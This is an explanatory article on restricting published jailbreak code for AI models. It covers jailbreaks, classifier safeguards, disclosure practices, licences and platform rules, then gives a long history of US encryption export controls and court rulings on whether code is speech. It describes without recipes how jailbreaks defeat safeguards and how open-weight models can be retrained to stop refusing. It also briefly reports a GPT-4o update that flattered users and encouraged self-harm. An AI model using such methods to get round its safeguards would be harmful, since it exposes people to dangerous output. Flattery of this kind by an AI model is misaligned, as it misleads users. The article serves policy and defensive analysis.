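# Use restrictions on published attack code for AI models: notices, licences, speech law and disclosure norms

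## What gets published with an AI attack, and what a restriction could do

A use restriction on AI attack code is any rule, from a one-line notice to a criminal statute, that limits what people may do with software written to defeat an AI model's safeguards. Researchers write such software to test how well the safeguards hold, and many publish it so that other researchers can check the results and companies can test their own products. The code often comes with a sentence limiting it to research or a licence forbidding harmful uses. Governments and software engineers argued over similar restrictions long before chatbots existed, first for encryption programs and later for exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software).

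### Jailbreaks, safeguards and patches

A jailbreak is a way of prompting or otherwise manipulating an AI model so that it produces what its safeguards should block. *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, also counts changes to the model's parameters. Many jailbreaks unlock only one kind of answer. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares it to a recipe and distinguishes it from a single occasion when a model says something toxic.

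Capable models have safeguards because much of what makes them useful also helps people who want to do harm. A model that finds security holes in a company's code so that staff can fix them will find the same holes for an intruder. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

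Companies therefore combine several defences. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes those for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check each exchange and block suspicious ones, and staff review past usage for patterns of abuse. The company sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones. Even so, it thinks full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any model.

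How a company can respond to a jailbreak depends on where the model runs. People use a hosted model through its maker's servers, so a change there reaches every user. After Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Users had nothing to install, but the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests.

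An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b. When an April 2025 update to GPT-4o was found to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI can't do this with downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month. Anyone with a copy can switch off the external filters, retrain the model until it stops refusing, and share the result, and nobody can monitor this. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

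*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary systems. Attack code aimed at a hosted model loses much of its value when the maker patches the model, but code aimed at an open-weight model keeps working on every existing copy. However, someone who has the weights can often remove the safeguards directly instead of using a jailbreak. Malicious actors may also be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

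### What a researcher can release

A researcher with a working attack can publish only a paper explaining the idea. They can also release attack code, which is software that produces or runs jailbreaks automatically. They can share working prompts, meaning the exact text that got past a given model, and the harmful outputs it gave in reply. A researcher can also put up a hosted tool, which is a website or service that runs the attack for anyone who visits.

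Papers on AI attacks vary widely in what they release. *FORGE* (2026), a study of attacks on AI research assistants, explains its method in enough detail for an audit but withholds the ready-made attack material and the scripts that build it. *ADVERSA* (2026) leaves the successful prompts out of both the paper and its online code repository, but researchers can request them from the author. Reviewers of *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) received the source code, while the raw prompts and replies are in a password-protected archive. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents for hacking and found that half released source code or prompts.

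Withholding part of an attack helps only if readers cannot easily rebuild it from what is published. A reader can run the code to generate the prompts, and can use the prompts to get the outputs until the target model is patched. Working backwards is harder. An experienced reader may be able to infer the idea from a set of prompts, but can learn little from outputs alone about how they were obtained. Dangerous instructions in the outputs, however, remain dangerous after the model is patched.

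The step from idea to code matters most for restrictions, and it has become easier. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published attacks into running code in about 28 minutes each, 8 of them from the paper's text alone. In a comparison of five attacks, the average success rate was 66.5% from the text alone and 86.3% with the original code. Ordinary machine-learning papers are harder to reproduce. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI agents on reproducing results from 100 conference papers. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained weights, and the best rate for papers without code was 15%. None of the four was among the strongest models of 2026, so current rates are probably higher.

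Withholding code therefore still makes more work for an imitator. The extra work is probably less for a jailbreak, which may be a short text or a small program, than for a method that involves training a new model. Sometimes there is almost none. *BreakFun* (2025), for example, omits runnable attack code for safety reasons, but its appendices give the details "needed to re-implement every result".

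A hosted tool is different because its operator keeps control of it. The operator can ask visitors who they are, log what they do and close the service, much as a company can with a hosted model. Anyone with the attack code and access to a model can set up such a tool, but visitors see only its output.

### Six kinds of restriction

| Restriction | Who imposes it | Whom it binds | What can follow a breach |
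|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The author | Nobody, unless a licence or contract adopts its words | Criticism |
| Licence | The copyright holder | People who copy, change or share the licensed material | A takedown request or a lawsuit |
| Confidentiality contract | Usually an AI company that takes in reports of flaws | The researcher who signed | Loss of payment or access; a lawsuit |
| Platform rule | A code-hosting site or an AI company | Account holders | Removal of content; suspension or closure of the account |
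| Statute or export control | A legislature or government agency | Everyone within its jurisdiction | Fines or prison; refusal of an export permit |
| Professional norm | Conferences, journals and colleagues | Researchers who want to publish and keep their standing | Rejection of a paper; loss of reputation |

A notice and a licence are easy to confuse because both are usually short texts in the same repository. The notice records what the author intends. The licence permits readers to copy the code, which would normally infringe copyright otherwise, and the copyright owner can attach conditions to that permission. Responsible-use licences use such conditions to forbid a list of harmful uses. However, copyright covers the code as written, not the idea behind it. Someone who rebuilds the attack from the paper may not have copied anything the licence covers, which is one reason it matters how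 easy the attack is to rebuild.

Confidentiality contracts apply before anything is public. Some AI companies run bounty programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws, and entrants sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's agreement, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote it, covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons bars participants from disclosing them without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. These contracts bind only the people who sign them, so anyone else who finds the same flaw is free to disclose it.

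Probing a model for harmful outputs breaches AI companies' usage policies, so a researcher may be in breach before writing any code. GitHub, which hosts much research code, is more permissive. Its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy allows security research that could help attackers as well as defenders, and recommends but does not require a disclaimer on such projects. GitHub restricts access only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, and temporarily where it can. Its *Acceptable Use Policies* also allow it to remove content or close an account, and the owner may appeal. Removal does not reach every copy, because GitHub's *Terms of Service* let any user "fork" a public repository (make a separate copy on the site), and this permission survives deletion of the original if someone has already forked it.

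Unlike licences and contracts, statutes bind people who never agreed to them. Export control is the branch of law that has affected published code most directly. It requires government permission before listed goods, software or technical information reach foreigners, and the United States long applied it to encryption programs. Statutes, including export controls, are weak against downloaders who live where the law has no practical reach.

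Professional norms are the loosest of the six, and they conflict. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) notes that major conferences and journals oblige authors to follow the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. But the open-science policy of the ACM's own security conference pushes authors to release their code. The norm most relevant to jailbreaks is coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells the maker of the flawed product first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. Researchers interpret this norm for themselves. *ADVERSA* notified no company, on the ground that the successful approaches were already widely known. Of the 54 papers in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, only 8 disclosed a flaw to those affected, limited access to the material or gave defenders advice specific to language models.

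### Four tests

People who argue about whether a restriction "works" often mean different things. Some mean that it binds users in law, so that someone with the right to sue or prosecute could win against a person who ignored it. Others mean that it deters users, which it can do without being legally binding, and a binding restriction may fail to deter. A company with a legal department may avoid code because of a notice that no court would enforce, while an anonymous fraudster may ignore a criminal statute. Deterrence is also hard to measure, because people who hold back leave no record of it.

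The third test is how long the restriction delays misuse. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity helps here because it scores how easily an attacker can obtain a technique separately from the effort of turning it into a working attack. Keeping the whole finding secret makes the technique harder to obtain, while a paper without code reveals the technique and leaves attackers only the work of implementing it. Rediscovery, when someone else independently finds the same flaw, can end either kind of delay early. The delay is most useful when the model's developer uses it to patch the flaw.

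The last test is whether the restriction settles who is to blame, in court or in the opinion of colleagues, when something goes wrong. GitHub, for example, makes users responsible for what they post "and any harm resulting from it". That clause protects GitHub, but it does not settle what the poster owes a victim or how blame is divided between the poster and whoever ran the code.

A hypothetical repository shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a university group finds a universal jailbreak for a hosted model and, on the day its paper appears, posts the attack code on GitHub under the name Tanager. The front page is marked "for research purposes only", but the licence file contains the MIT licence, a short, very common software licence that permits any use as long as copies keep the copyright notice. This combination is realistic. The evaluation code for *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks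 against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) is under the MIT licence, although the paper describes the intended use as restricted to defensive research.

Tanager's notice has very little legal effect, because the licence permits what the notice discourages. It may have some deterrent effect on careful users, such as a bank's security team, who might write to the group before running the code. It does not delay a fraudster, who can download the code on the morning it is released. The notice is more useful for protecting the group from blame. If the university's ethics board asks questions, the group can cite the notice as evidence that nobody meant to help criminals, though it is uncertain how much weight a court would give that.

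Suppose the group replaces the MIT licence with a responsible-use licence. It then has at least an arguable legal claim against anyone who copies the code for fraud, provided it can find that person and is willing to pay for a lawsuit. But the fraudster can still get the code as soon as it is published. Suppose instead that the group keeps the MIT licence, tells the company about the jailbreak, and withholds the paper and code for ninety days while the company builds a patch. The licence still permits every use, but fraud with that model may start later or never start. If the target were an open-weight model, the company could use the ninety days to produce a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it.

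## How the United States tried to control encryption code, 1977 to 2021

Encryption turns a readable message into one that only a person with the right key can read. Until the 1970s its users were mostly governments and armed forces, and the United States controlled exports of it as it controlled exports of weapons. When academics and hobbyists began to publish encryption methods and programs, officials tried to apply the same controls to those publications. As with attack code for open-weight models, nobody could recall or disable a copy of a program once it had left the country. Unlike attack code, encryption is meant to protect its user, and officials worried that the user might be a foreign general or a drug smuggler.

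### Why encryption counted as a munition

The American system of export control grew out of the early Cold War and had two branches, as Diffie and Landau explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000). The State Department licensed munitions, and the Commerce Department licensed "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. After the Second World War, almost everyone who bought encryption equipment wanted it for military use, so officials put all of it on the munitions list and kept it there long after banks and computer makers needed it. They tried to separate military from civilian encryption by strength, but a bank moving a billion dollars needs encryption as strong as an army's.

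The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised the State Department on what to control. It had reason to resist even weak encryption, because interception equipment must identify messages worth recording within a fraction of a second, and widespread encryption makes that much harder.

An exporter of munitions needed a separate licence for each sale, naming the product and the actual customer. Approval took weeks or months. Software companies often sold through resellers and did not know who the final customer would be. The law also let officials block an export they judged militarily unwise, even when the buyer could get the same thing from another country.

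Under U.S. rules, "export" covered much more than shipping a product. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit described the rules in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a free-speech case that the mathematician Daniel Bernstein brought over an encryption program he wanted to publish. By then the Commerce Department had taken over most encryption licensing. Its rules treated showing software to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. They also covered putting encryption software on a website that people abroad could reach, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions against foreign downloads. In the Federal Register (1996), the department described one acceptable set of precautions, which ordinary public download pages lacked. The site had to check that each computer requesting the file was in the United States, warn the user about export controls, and require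 the user to acknowledge the warning.

Officials reviewed licence applications case by case, under rules that gave no test more specific than whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but there was no deadline after a referral. A rejected applicant could appeal within the department, which had to answer "within a reasonable time", but no court could review the final decision. Under the earlier State Department system, a statute also barred courts from reviewing the decision to treat an item as a munition, although an exporter could still challenge the rules as unconstitutional.

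### The letter of 1977

The first dispute was over research papers. In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that had published work on encryption by Martin Hellman of Stanford University. Hellman and Whitfield Diffie had recently introduced public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Meyer warned that the IEEE and its authors could be prosecuted under arms-export law. Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) recounts that Meyer gave only his home address but worked for the National Security Agency (NSA).

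Hellman was due to present new work with two students at an IEEE symposium that October. Stanford's lawyer concluded that they could legally publish, but acknowledged that Meyer disagreed. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), he also told Hellman that the university would defend him but could not go to jail for him. The lawyer advised against letting the students speak, because the university would find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. The students stood on stage while Hellman gave their talks, and nobody prosecuted any of them.

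The threat therefore changed who spoke but did not keep any information from the audience. It also came late, because three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had offered that summer to send a report on RSA, their public-key system, to anyone who mailed them a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for one.

Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director that summer, first sought a law restricting encryption research, but the proposal had no chance in Congress. He then set up a voluntary system in which researchers could send papers to the agency before publication. It lasted about a decade and collapsed as uses for encryption multiplied. The NSA had more success where it held some formal power. It imposed a secrecy order on a patent application from a University of Wisconsin professor, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the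 Information Society* (1996). It also negotiated a shorter key for the national Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM, which designed the system, had planned a 64-bit key and the agency wanted 48 bits, and they settled on 56.

### PGP and the Zimmermann investigation

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program that used far longer keys than the export rules allowed. Other people put copies on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Zimmermann became the target of a criminal investigation, and a federal grand jury in San Jose examined the case for more than a year. The investigation ended in 1996 without charges.

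The grand jury gave no reason, but Diffie and Landau suspect that a book contributed to its decision. MIT Press had published the complete source code of PGP in print, in a typeface designed for scanners to read easily. The government did not try to stop publication, and so did not contest the implied claim that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the book. If officials could not stop a book of code, they would have had trouble persuading a jury that the same code on the internet was an illegal arms export. This explanation is plausible, but no prosecutor has confirmed it.

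Zimmermann's supporters later used the print exemption to export PGP. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed volumes of the PGP 5.0 source code and released a working international edition. Other campaigners mocked the rules by printing a few lines of RSA code on T-shirts and labelling the shirts as munitions.

The law could harm individuals even without a conviction. Zimmermann spent years under threat of prosecution, and anyone thinking of publishing a similar program could see that. But the threat did not remove PGP from computers abroad, and a conviction would not have done so either.

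### Karn's book and Karn's disk

In February 1994 the engineer Phil Karn tested the print exemption by asking the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several strong encryption programs. The department cleared the book in under three weeks. When Karn then asked about a floppy disk holding the same code, the department ruled that the disk was a munition.

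Karn appealed twice within the department and received his final refusal in June 1995, fifteen months after he first asked about the disk. The department was supposed to answer such requests within 15 days and appeals within 30, according to his own history of the dispute, *The Applied Cryptography Case*, but the second appeal took six months.

The U.S. Department of State (1995) explained in its final letter that it controlled the disk because the software "can function to encrypt communications", regardless of what information it also contained. Source code must be compiled, or translated into object code, before a machine can execute it, but the department answered that anyone could do this "with little effort". On this view the disk was a piece of equipment, unlike the book, which only described such equipment.

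Karn sued, and in March 1996 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against him in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*. Judge Charles Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing whether the disk was a munition. He assumed without deciding that the First Amendment protected the code, then applied intermediate scrutiny, the test for rules that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its ideas. Such a rule stands if it serves an important government interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. Richey found that the restriction on the disk passed because the government aimed to keep foreign targets from encrypting their messages.

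Karn had objected that foreigners could already get the same code from the book or the internet. Richey refused to consider whether this was true because he regarded the control as a foreign-policy judgement for the President. He added that without the restriction more encryption products would certainly be available to foreign intelligence services. Karn also argued that it was irrational to control the disk but not the book. But he had conceded that using the code from the book took more time and effort than using the disk, and Richey found this difference enough to make the distinction rational.

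The concession is the best practical argument for the rule, but it supports only a short delay. Someone abroad had to type or scan the pages and correct the errors, but once one person had posted the result, nobody else needed the book. Karn wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000) that the code on his disk had been on foreign websites for years. Similarly, if a researcher publishes an AI attack but withholds the code, the delay ends for everyone when one reader shares a rebuilt version.

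Officials knew that the distinction between printed and electronic code was fragile. When the Commerce Department took over encryption export controls in December 1996, it continued to exempt printed code from the controls on electronic code, but reserved the option of restricting print that a scanner could easily read. The Ninth Circuit later noted that this left publishers unsure whether even a book was exempt.

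The change of department also interrupted Karn's appeal. It took effect eleven days before the appeal judges were due to hear him, and they sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules. Karn wrote that the government "threw a monkey wrench into the case", though the administration had announced its new encryption policy in October and ordered the change in November. A new judge granted him an evidentiary hearing in February 1999. The government relaxed its rules before the court decided the case, and Karn let it end as moot, writing that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

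### Weak encryption for export, and its cost

The controls had much more effect on companies. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed on quick approval for products whose keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and an ordinary personal computer of 1992 could break one in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the number of values an eavesdropper must try, so a 56-bit key is about 65,000 times harder to break this way.

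That was too weak for business plans or personnel records, but American companies sold it widely. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and could not afford to lose them. Building two versions of a product was expensive, especially when the two had to work together, and it made it obvious to foreign customers that they were getting the worse one. Many companies therefore sold weak encryption to everyone, even though no law restricted what Americans could use at home. Diffie and Landau argue that the government came to value export control's effect on the American market at least as much as its effect abroad.

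Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, built an American edition with full-strength encryption and a weaker international edition. The latter was limited to 40-bit keys for messages and 512-bit keys for RSA, which needs much longer keys for the same security. Downloading the American edition was so much trouble that most users in the United States ended up with the international one.

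Programmers left the weak settings in web software after the rules that had produced them ended, so that new products could still connect to old ones. In March 2015 researchers announced the FREAK attack, which let someone positioned between a browser and a website downgrade the connection to a 512-bit export key. Such keys were by then easy to break. Logjam, announced two months later, exploited export settings in a different method of agreeing on keys. Both attacks exposed ordinary web users, many of them American, fifteen years after the government had stopped limiting exports by key length.

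It is harder to establish how much the controls helped American intelligence. Diffie and Landau judge that the controls prevented the widespread use of encryption for forty of the fifty years they were in force. For part of that period, Inman recalled, the new methods spread more slowly than he had feared because almost nobody outside governments wanted them: "You had a supply but no demand for it." If he is right, some of the delay would have happened without the controls. The controls had their clearest independent effect in the 1990s, when demand existed and companies held back strong products they already knew how to build.

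### Who obeyed

There is good evidence that the rules bound firms with products to sell. A company had an address, a product line and foreign customers it could lose, and it needed the same officials to approve its next product. Some vendors told a National Research Council study that needing that approval gave them a reason to keep quiet about their complaints. The evidence is weaker that the rules did not bind people copying files.

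The rules also constrained individuals who published under their own names, because they had jobs and reputations to protect and officials could easily find them. Bernstein asked for permission before publishing his program, and the State Department initially told him that he needed a licence even for the academic paper describing it. It withdrew that requirement for the paper after he sued. The Ninth Circuit's opinion also mentions a programmer whom officials found in violation for posting encryption software online, and the law professor Peter Junger, who held back his work for fear of breaking the rules.

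Diffie and Landau report that most researchers ignored the rules and that compliance was low among people distributing open-source software, whose source code anyone may read and change. Someone downloading PGP in another country, where the law was hard to enforce, had even less reason to comply. The controls therefore deterred some first publishers but had almost no effect on people who later copied or downloaded the code. Deterring first publishers could keep a program from foreign users only if every capable publisher obeyed.

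Open-source development made this problem worse. An American group could publish an operating system without encryption, and programmers abroad could use the source code to add it. The licensing system was built for finished products from manufacturers whom officials could hold responsible, and it did not fit loose groups of volunteers in several countries.

### The retreat, 1996 to 2021

The government kept tight control of encryption exports when it moved their licensing to the Commerce Department in December 1996, although the move looked like a relaxation because Commerce normally licensed civilian goods. It transferred State Department licensing staff to Commerce and wrote special rules for encryption. Commerce ordinarily exempted software that was already public and had procedures for considering whether foreign suppliers offered a product, but it applied neither to encryption. President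 Clinton stated in his order that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad.

The government instead offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to developing or selling "key recovery" systems, which would let officials with legal authority read encrypted messages without the user's knowledge. Companies had to submit a business plan and renew their permission every six months. The scheme ended early, in September 1998, when the government allowed freer export of 56-bit products. By then, customers around the world wanted 128-bit encryption.

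The decisive change took effect on 14 January 2000 under *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office in charge. Companies could now sell encryption of any strength to non-government customers in most countries after a technical review. Public source code needed no review, even if the publisher charged a fee or royalty for commercial use. The publisher only had to email the bureau the code's internet address, or a copy of the code, by the time of posting. Later users did not have to notify anyone.

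Under the rule, posting code on an open website also no longer counted as knowingly exporting it to the seven countries that remained off limits, including Iran and North Korea. Publishers did not have to screen visitors. In October the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) extended similar treatment to object code compiled from eligible public source code, if publishers gave it away free. A volunteer project could then distribute a ready-to-run program along with its source code.

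The email duty was a small burden, but Diffie and Landau thought it might still be an unconstitutional restraint on publication. They also doubted that it was useful, since the intelligence agencies it served presumably watched the web already. The duty lasted for two decades, until the renamed Bureau of Industry and Security ended it for most public source code in March 2021. The rule that ended it implemented decisions of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their export controls. The duty now applies only to "non-standard cryptography", which broadly means proprietary or unpublished methods. The bureau's current *Encryption items* rule otherwise excludes public encryption source code from the export regulations, even when commercial users must pay for it.

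Some sales of commercial encryption products to some destinations still require a licence. But the bureau now states in its guidance that no level of encryption is "unexportable" under the main licence exception, a major change from American policy in 1992.

### Why the government gave way

Industry pressure best fits the timing of the government's main retreat. By 1999 a bill to loosen the controls had passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it and was heading for a vote by the full chamber. The administration then announced that it would make similar changes by regulation, which let it keep authority that a statute would have taken away. Vice President Al Gore, who made the announcement, was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. The government also had its own reason to loosen the controls. It was buying more commercial software to save money, and companies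 would not build strong encryption into that software if they could not sell it abroad.

Foreign availability mattered mostly through this commercial pressure. It failed every time as a legal argument, since the President, in his order, and Judge Richey both set it aside. But foreign rivals selling strong encryption were a serious problem for American companies, which could complain to Congress. European governments added to the pressure. Many were alarmed by reports that the United States was using its interception network for commercial spying, and in June 2000 the European Union freed most encryption trade among its members and close partners. The United States matched the change within weeks. The European change came after the January rule and so cannot explain it, although American officials had already promised to respond if Europe moved first.

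The courts probably had their greatest influence on the treatment of source code. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, four months before the administration announced that it would loosen export controls. Because the ruling covered only source code, the litigation gave officials a strong reason to exempt public source code, which they did, but little reason to let companies sell finished products more freely. Government lawyers had already won a rehearing before a larger panel, so the May opinion no longer stood. After the new rules appeared, they asked the court to treat the case as moot, and the rehearing never took place. The government avoided the risk that the Supreme Court would strike down its power to license source code before publication.

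## Court rulings on whether code is speech, 1996 to 2026

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". When someone challenges a restriction on published code, a court has to decide whether the code counts as speech (which lawyers call coverage) and, if it does, whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it (protection). Code is hard to classify because the same text can explain a method to a programmer and make a computer carry it out.

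The Supreme Court has never settled how the First Amendment applies to code. Rulings by each of the thirteen federal appeals courts below it bind only the lower federal courts in that court's region, usually a group of states. Four of these appeals courts wrote the opinions that lawyers cite most. Two concerned encryption, one concerned DVDs, and the latest concerned files for printing guns.

### Source code as scientific writing

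Daniel Bernstein invented his encryption method, Snuffle, as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described it in a paper with equations, in source code that filled fewer than four printed pages, and in English instructions that restated the code. The code could not encrypt anything until users added a hash function, a component that turns any input into an output of fixed size. Bernstein left it out partly to make a political point. The export rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, and he wanted to show how easily a programmer could turn a hash function into encryption.

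In 1996 Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal trial judge in California, ruled that Daniel Bernstein's source code was speech. She then struck down the State Department's licensing rules as a prior restraint, a government rule or order that stops speech before publication. She did the same to the Commerce Department's rules in 1997. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed with her in May 1999, by two votes to one.

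American courts distrust rules that require a licence to speak, because applicants may censor themselves to please officials and officials can easily hide abuses of power. The majority asked whether the export rules gave officials too much discretion, and whether the rules were tied closely enough to expression to create a real risk of censorship. The rules clearly gave too much discretion, and the majority called their national-security and foreign-policy standard for refusing a licence "little better than no constraint at all".

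The majority relied on cryptographers' testimony, which the government did not rebut, to link source code to expression. The cryptographers said they use source code much as mathematicians use equations, because it states a method more precisely than English can. Colleagues can also compile the code and test whether the method is secure. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a manual because it can control a computer without conveying anything to the user. The majority replied that a computer can't use source code until someone compiles it. It added that the government's argument would also apply to spoken words, since computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that the government could not gain the power to license speech just because a machine responded to it.

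A licensing system for speech can be constitutional if it has strict safeguards. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time, and a court must be able to review a refusal quickly. The Supreme Court has sometimes also required the government to start the court case and justify the restriction. The export rules failed on both time limits and court review, so the majority did not need to consider the third safeguard.

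The Bernstein ruling was narrower than is often assumed. The majority wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code. It objected to the licensing system, so it did not decide whether a clear law with deadlines and court review could have restricted the same program. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it and have no interest in discussing it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to him, but not challenge the whole system.

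The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion on 30 September 1999 in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), which ordered a rehearing that never took place. The opinion is therefore no longer binding, but judges in other regions still read it for its reasoning.

The second encryption case produced a broader rule that is still in force. Peter Junger, who taught computer law at Case Western in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed an export licence. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print without a licence, but he would have needed one for an electronic copy if it contained the controlled software. A trial judge ruled against Junger, reasoning that the code's function outweighed anything it expressed.

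In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. They compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Unlike the Ninth Circuit, they did not ask how people in a particular field actually use source code.

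On this view, a program's function matters only later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for the restriction. The Sixth Circuit said the trial court should weigh those reasons under intermediate scrutiny, the test that the export restriction on Karn's disk had passed. Under that test, the government must show that the harm is real, "not merely conjectural", and that its rule will reduce the harm directly and materially.

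The court never decided whether the export rules could pass that test, because the government had relaxed them in January, after the judges heard the arguments. It sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new version. The holding that source code is speech still binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

### The DVD case

The next case tested a ban on publication that Congress had passed. Film studios encrypted their DVDs and gave the decryption keys only to manufacturers that promised to keep them secret. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, worked with two people he had met online to extract the keys from a licensed player. He then wrote DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption so users can copy a film to a computer. He seems to have wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, an operating system that had no licensed player.

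A year earlier Congress had passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans offering the public technology designed mainly to get around such locks. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted DeCSS in November 1999 with an article about how the encryption had failed. He said his readers expected to see the evidence. Eight studios sued him in January 2000 and won a court order that barred him from posting the program or knowingly linking to it. The Second Circuit appeals court upheld the order in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001).

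The Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech, and it included object code because some experienced programmers can read it. Instructions do not lose protection merely because they need a computer, just as a recipe is still speech even though the cook needs an oven. But a person must understand a recipe and act on it to get a result, while a program can produce its result after one click, and the user can send that result around the world. The court therefore treated code as a mixture of speech and function.

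This distinction decided the case. The DMCA applied to DeCSS because the program decrypted DVDs, regardless of what its code might teach a reader. The judges compared it to a skeleton key. A law against selling keys that open jail cells is not aimed at speech, even if some of the keys have a slogan engraved on them. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to such a law. If the law had restricted DeCSS because of the ideas in it, the government would have needed a compelling reason and the least restrictive means.

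Protecting copyrighted films was clearly an important enough interest. The harder issue was whether the ban restricted much more speech than necessary. Corley had proposed no way to publish the informative part of DeCSS without giving everyone a working tool. The government could have punished only the people who copied films, but intermediate scrutiny does not require it to choose the least restrictive option.

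The court also had to address its earlier ruling on a program that gave currency traders buy and sell signals. The sellers had told customers to follow the program "with no second-guessing", and the court had refused to treat its signals as protected speech because the user's judgement played no part. In Corley's case, the Second Circuit used that ruling to distinguish a programmer's communication with a computer, which is never protected, from communication with a user, which may be. It treated code that another programmer can read and learn from as speech.

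Links were harder to rule on because a page that contains a banned program may also contain plenty of lawful material. Lewis Kaplan, the trial judge, allowed a ban on linking only where there was clear and convincing evidence that the person knew the program was on the linked page, knew that nobody could lawfully offer it, and made the link in order to spread it. The appeals court upheld the ban on Corley's links but did not decide whether other cases need such a strict test.

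The order did little to stop DeCSS from spreading. The program was already on hundreds of websites by the end of 1999, and many of their owners ignored the studios' letters. When Kaplan first ordered Corley to take the program down, in January 2000, Corley obeyed but kept his links to other copies and urged other sites to post it. He called this "electronic civil disobedience". The wider order in August also covered the links. Kaplan acknowledged that DeCSS was widely available but hoped his decision would warn others. In November 2001, the appeals judges noted that the program was still widely available.

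The order therefore bound Corley without keeping the program from anyone who wanted it. It may have discouraged some people from posting similar programs, but that effect can't be measured from this case. Kaplan had justified the ban by pointing out that everyone who receives a decryption program can pass on a perfect copy. That is a good reason to act before a program appears, but it also explains why an order against one publisher achieved so little afterwards.

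The ruling still binds federal trial courts in Connecticut, New York and Vermont. It is the most useful of the older cases to a government that wants to restrict attack code, because it upheld a ban on publishing a program that defeats a safeguard. But the ban came from a statute about copyrighted works, so a government would need a law that covers AI attack code before it could rely on the reasoning.

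### Printed guns and the 2026 test

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue unless the company stopped publishing them for the state's residents. The company took the files off its website and for a few months mailed them to customers on memory devices. That November the state made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey who was not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun. The company resumed online distribution in 2020 but now screens visitors and refuses people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence. Like the export rules, the threat of prosecution had the most effect on a business that officials could find.

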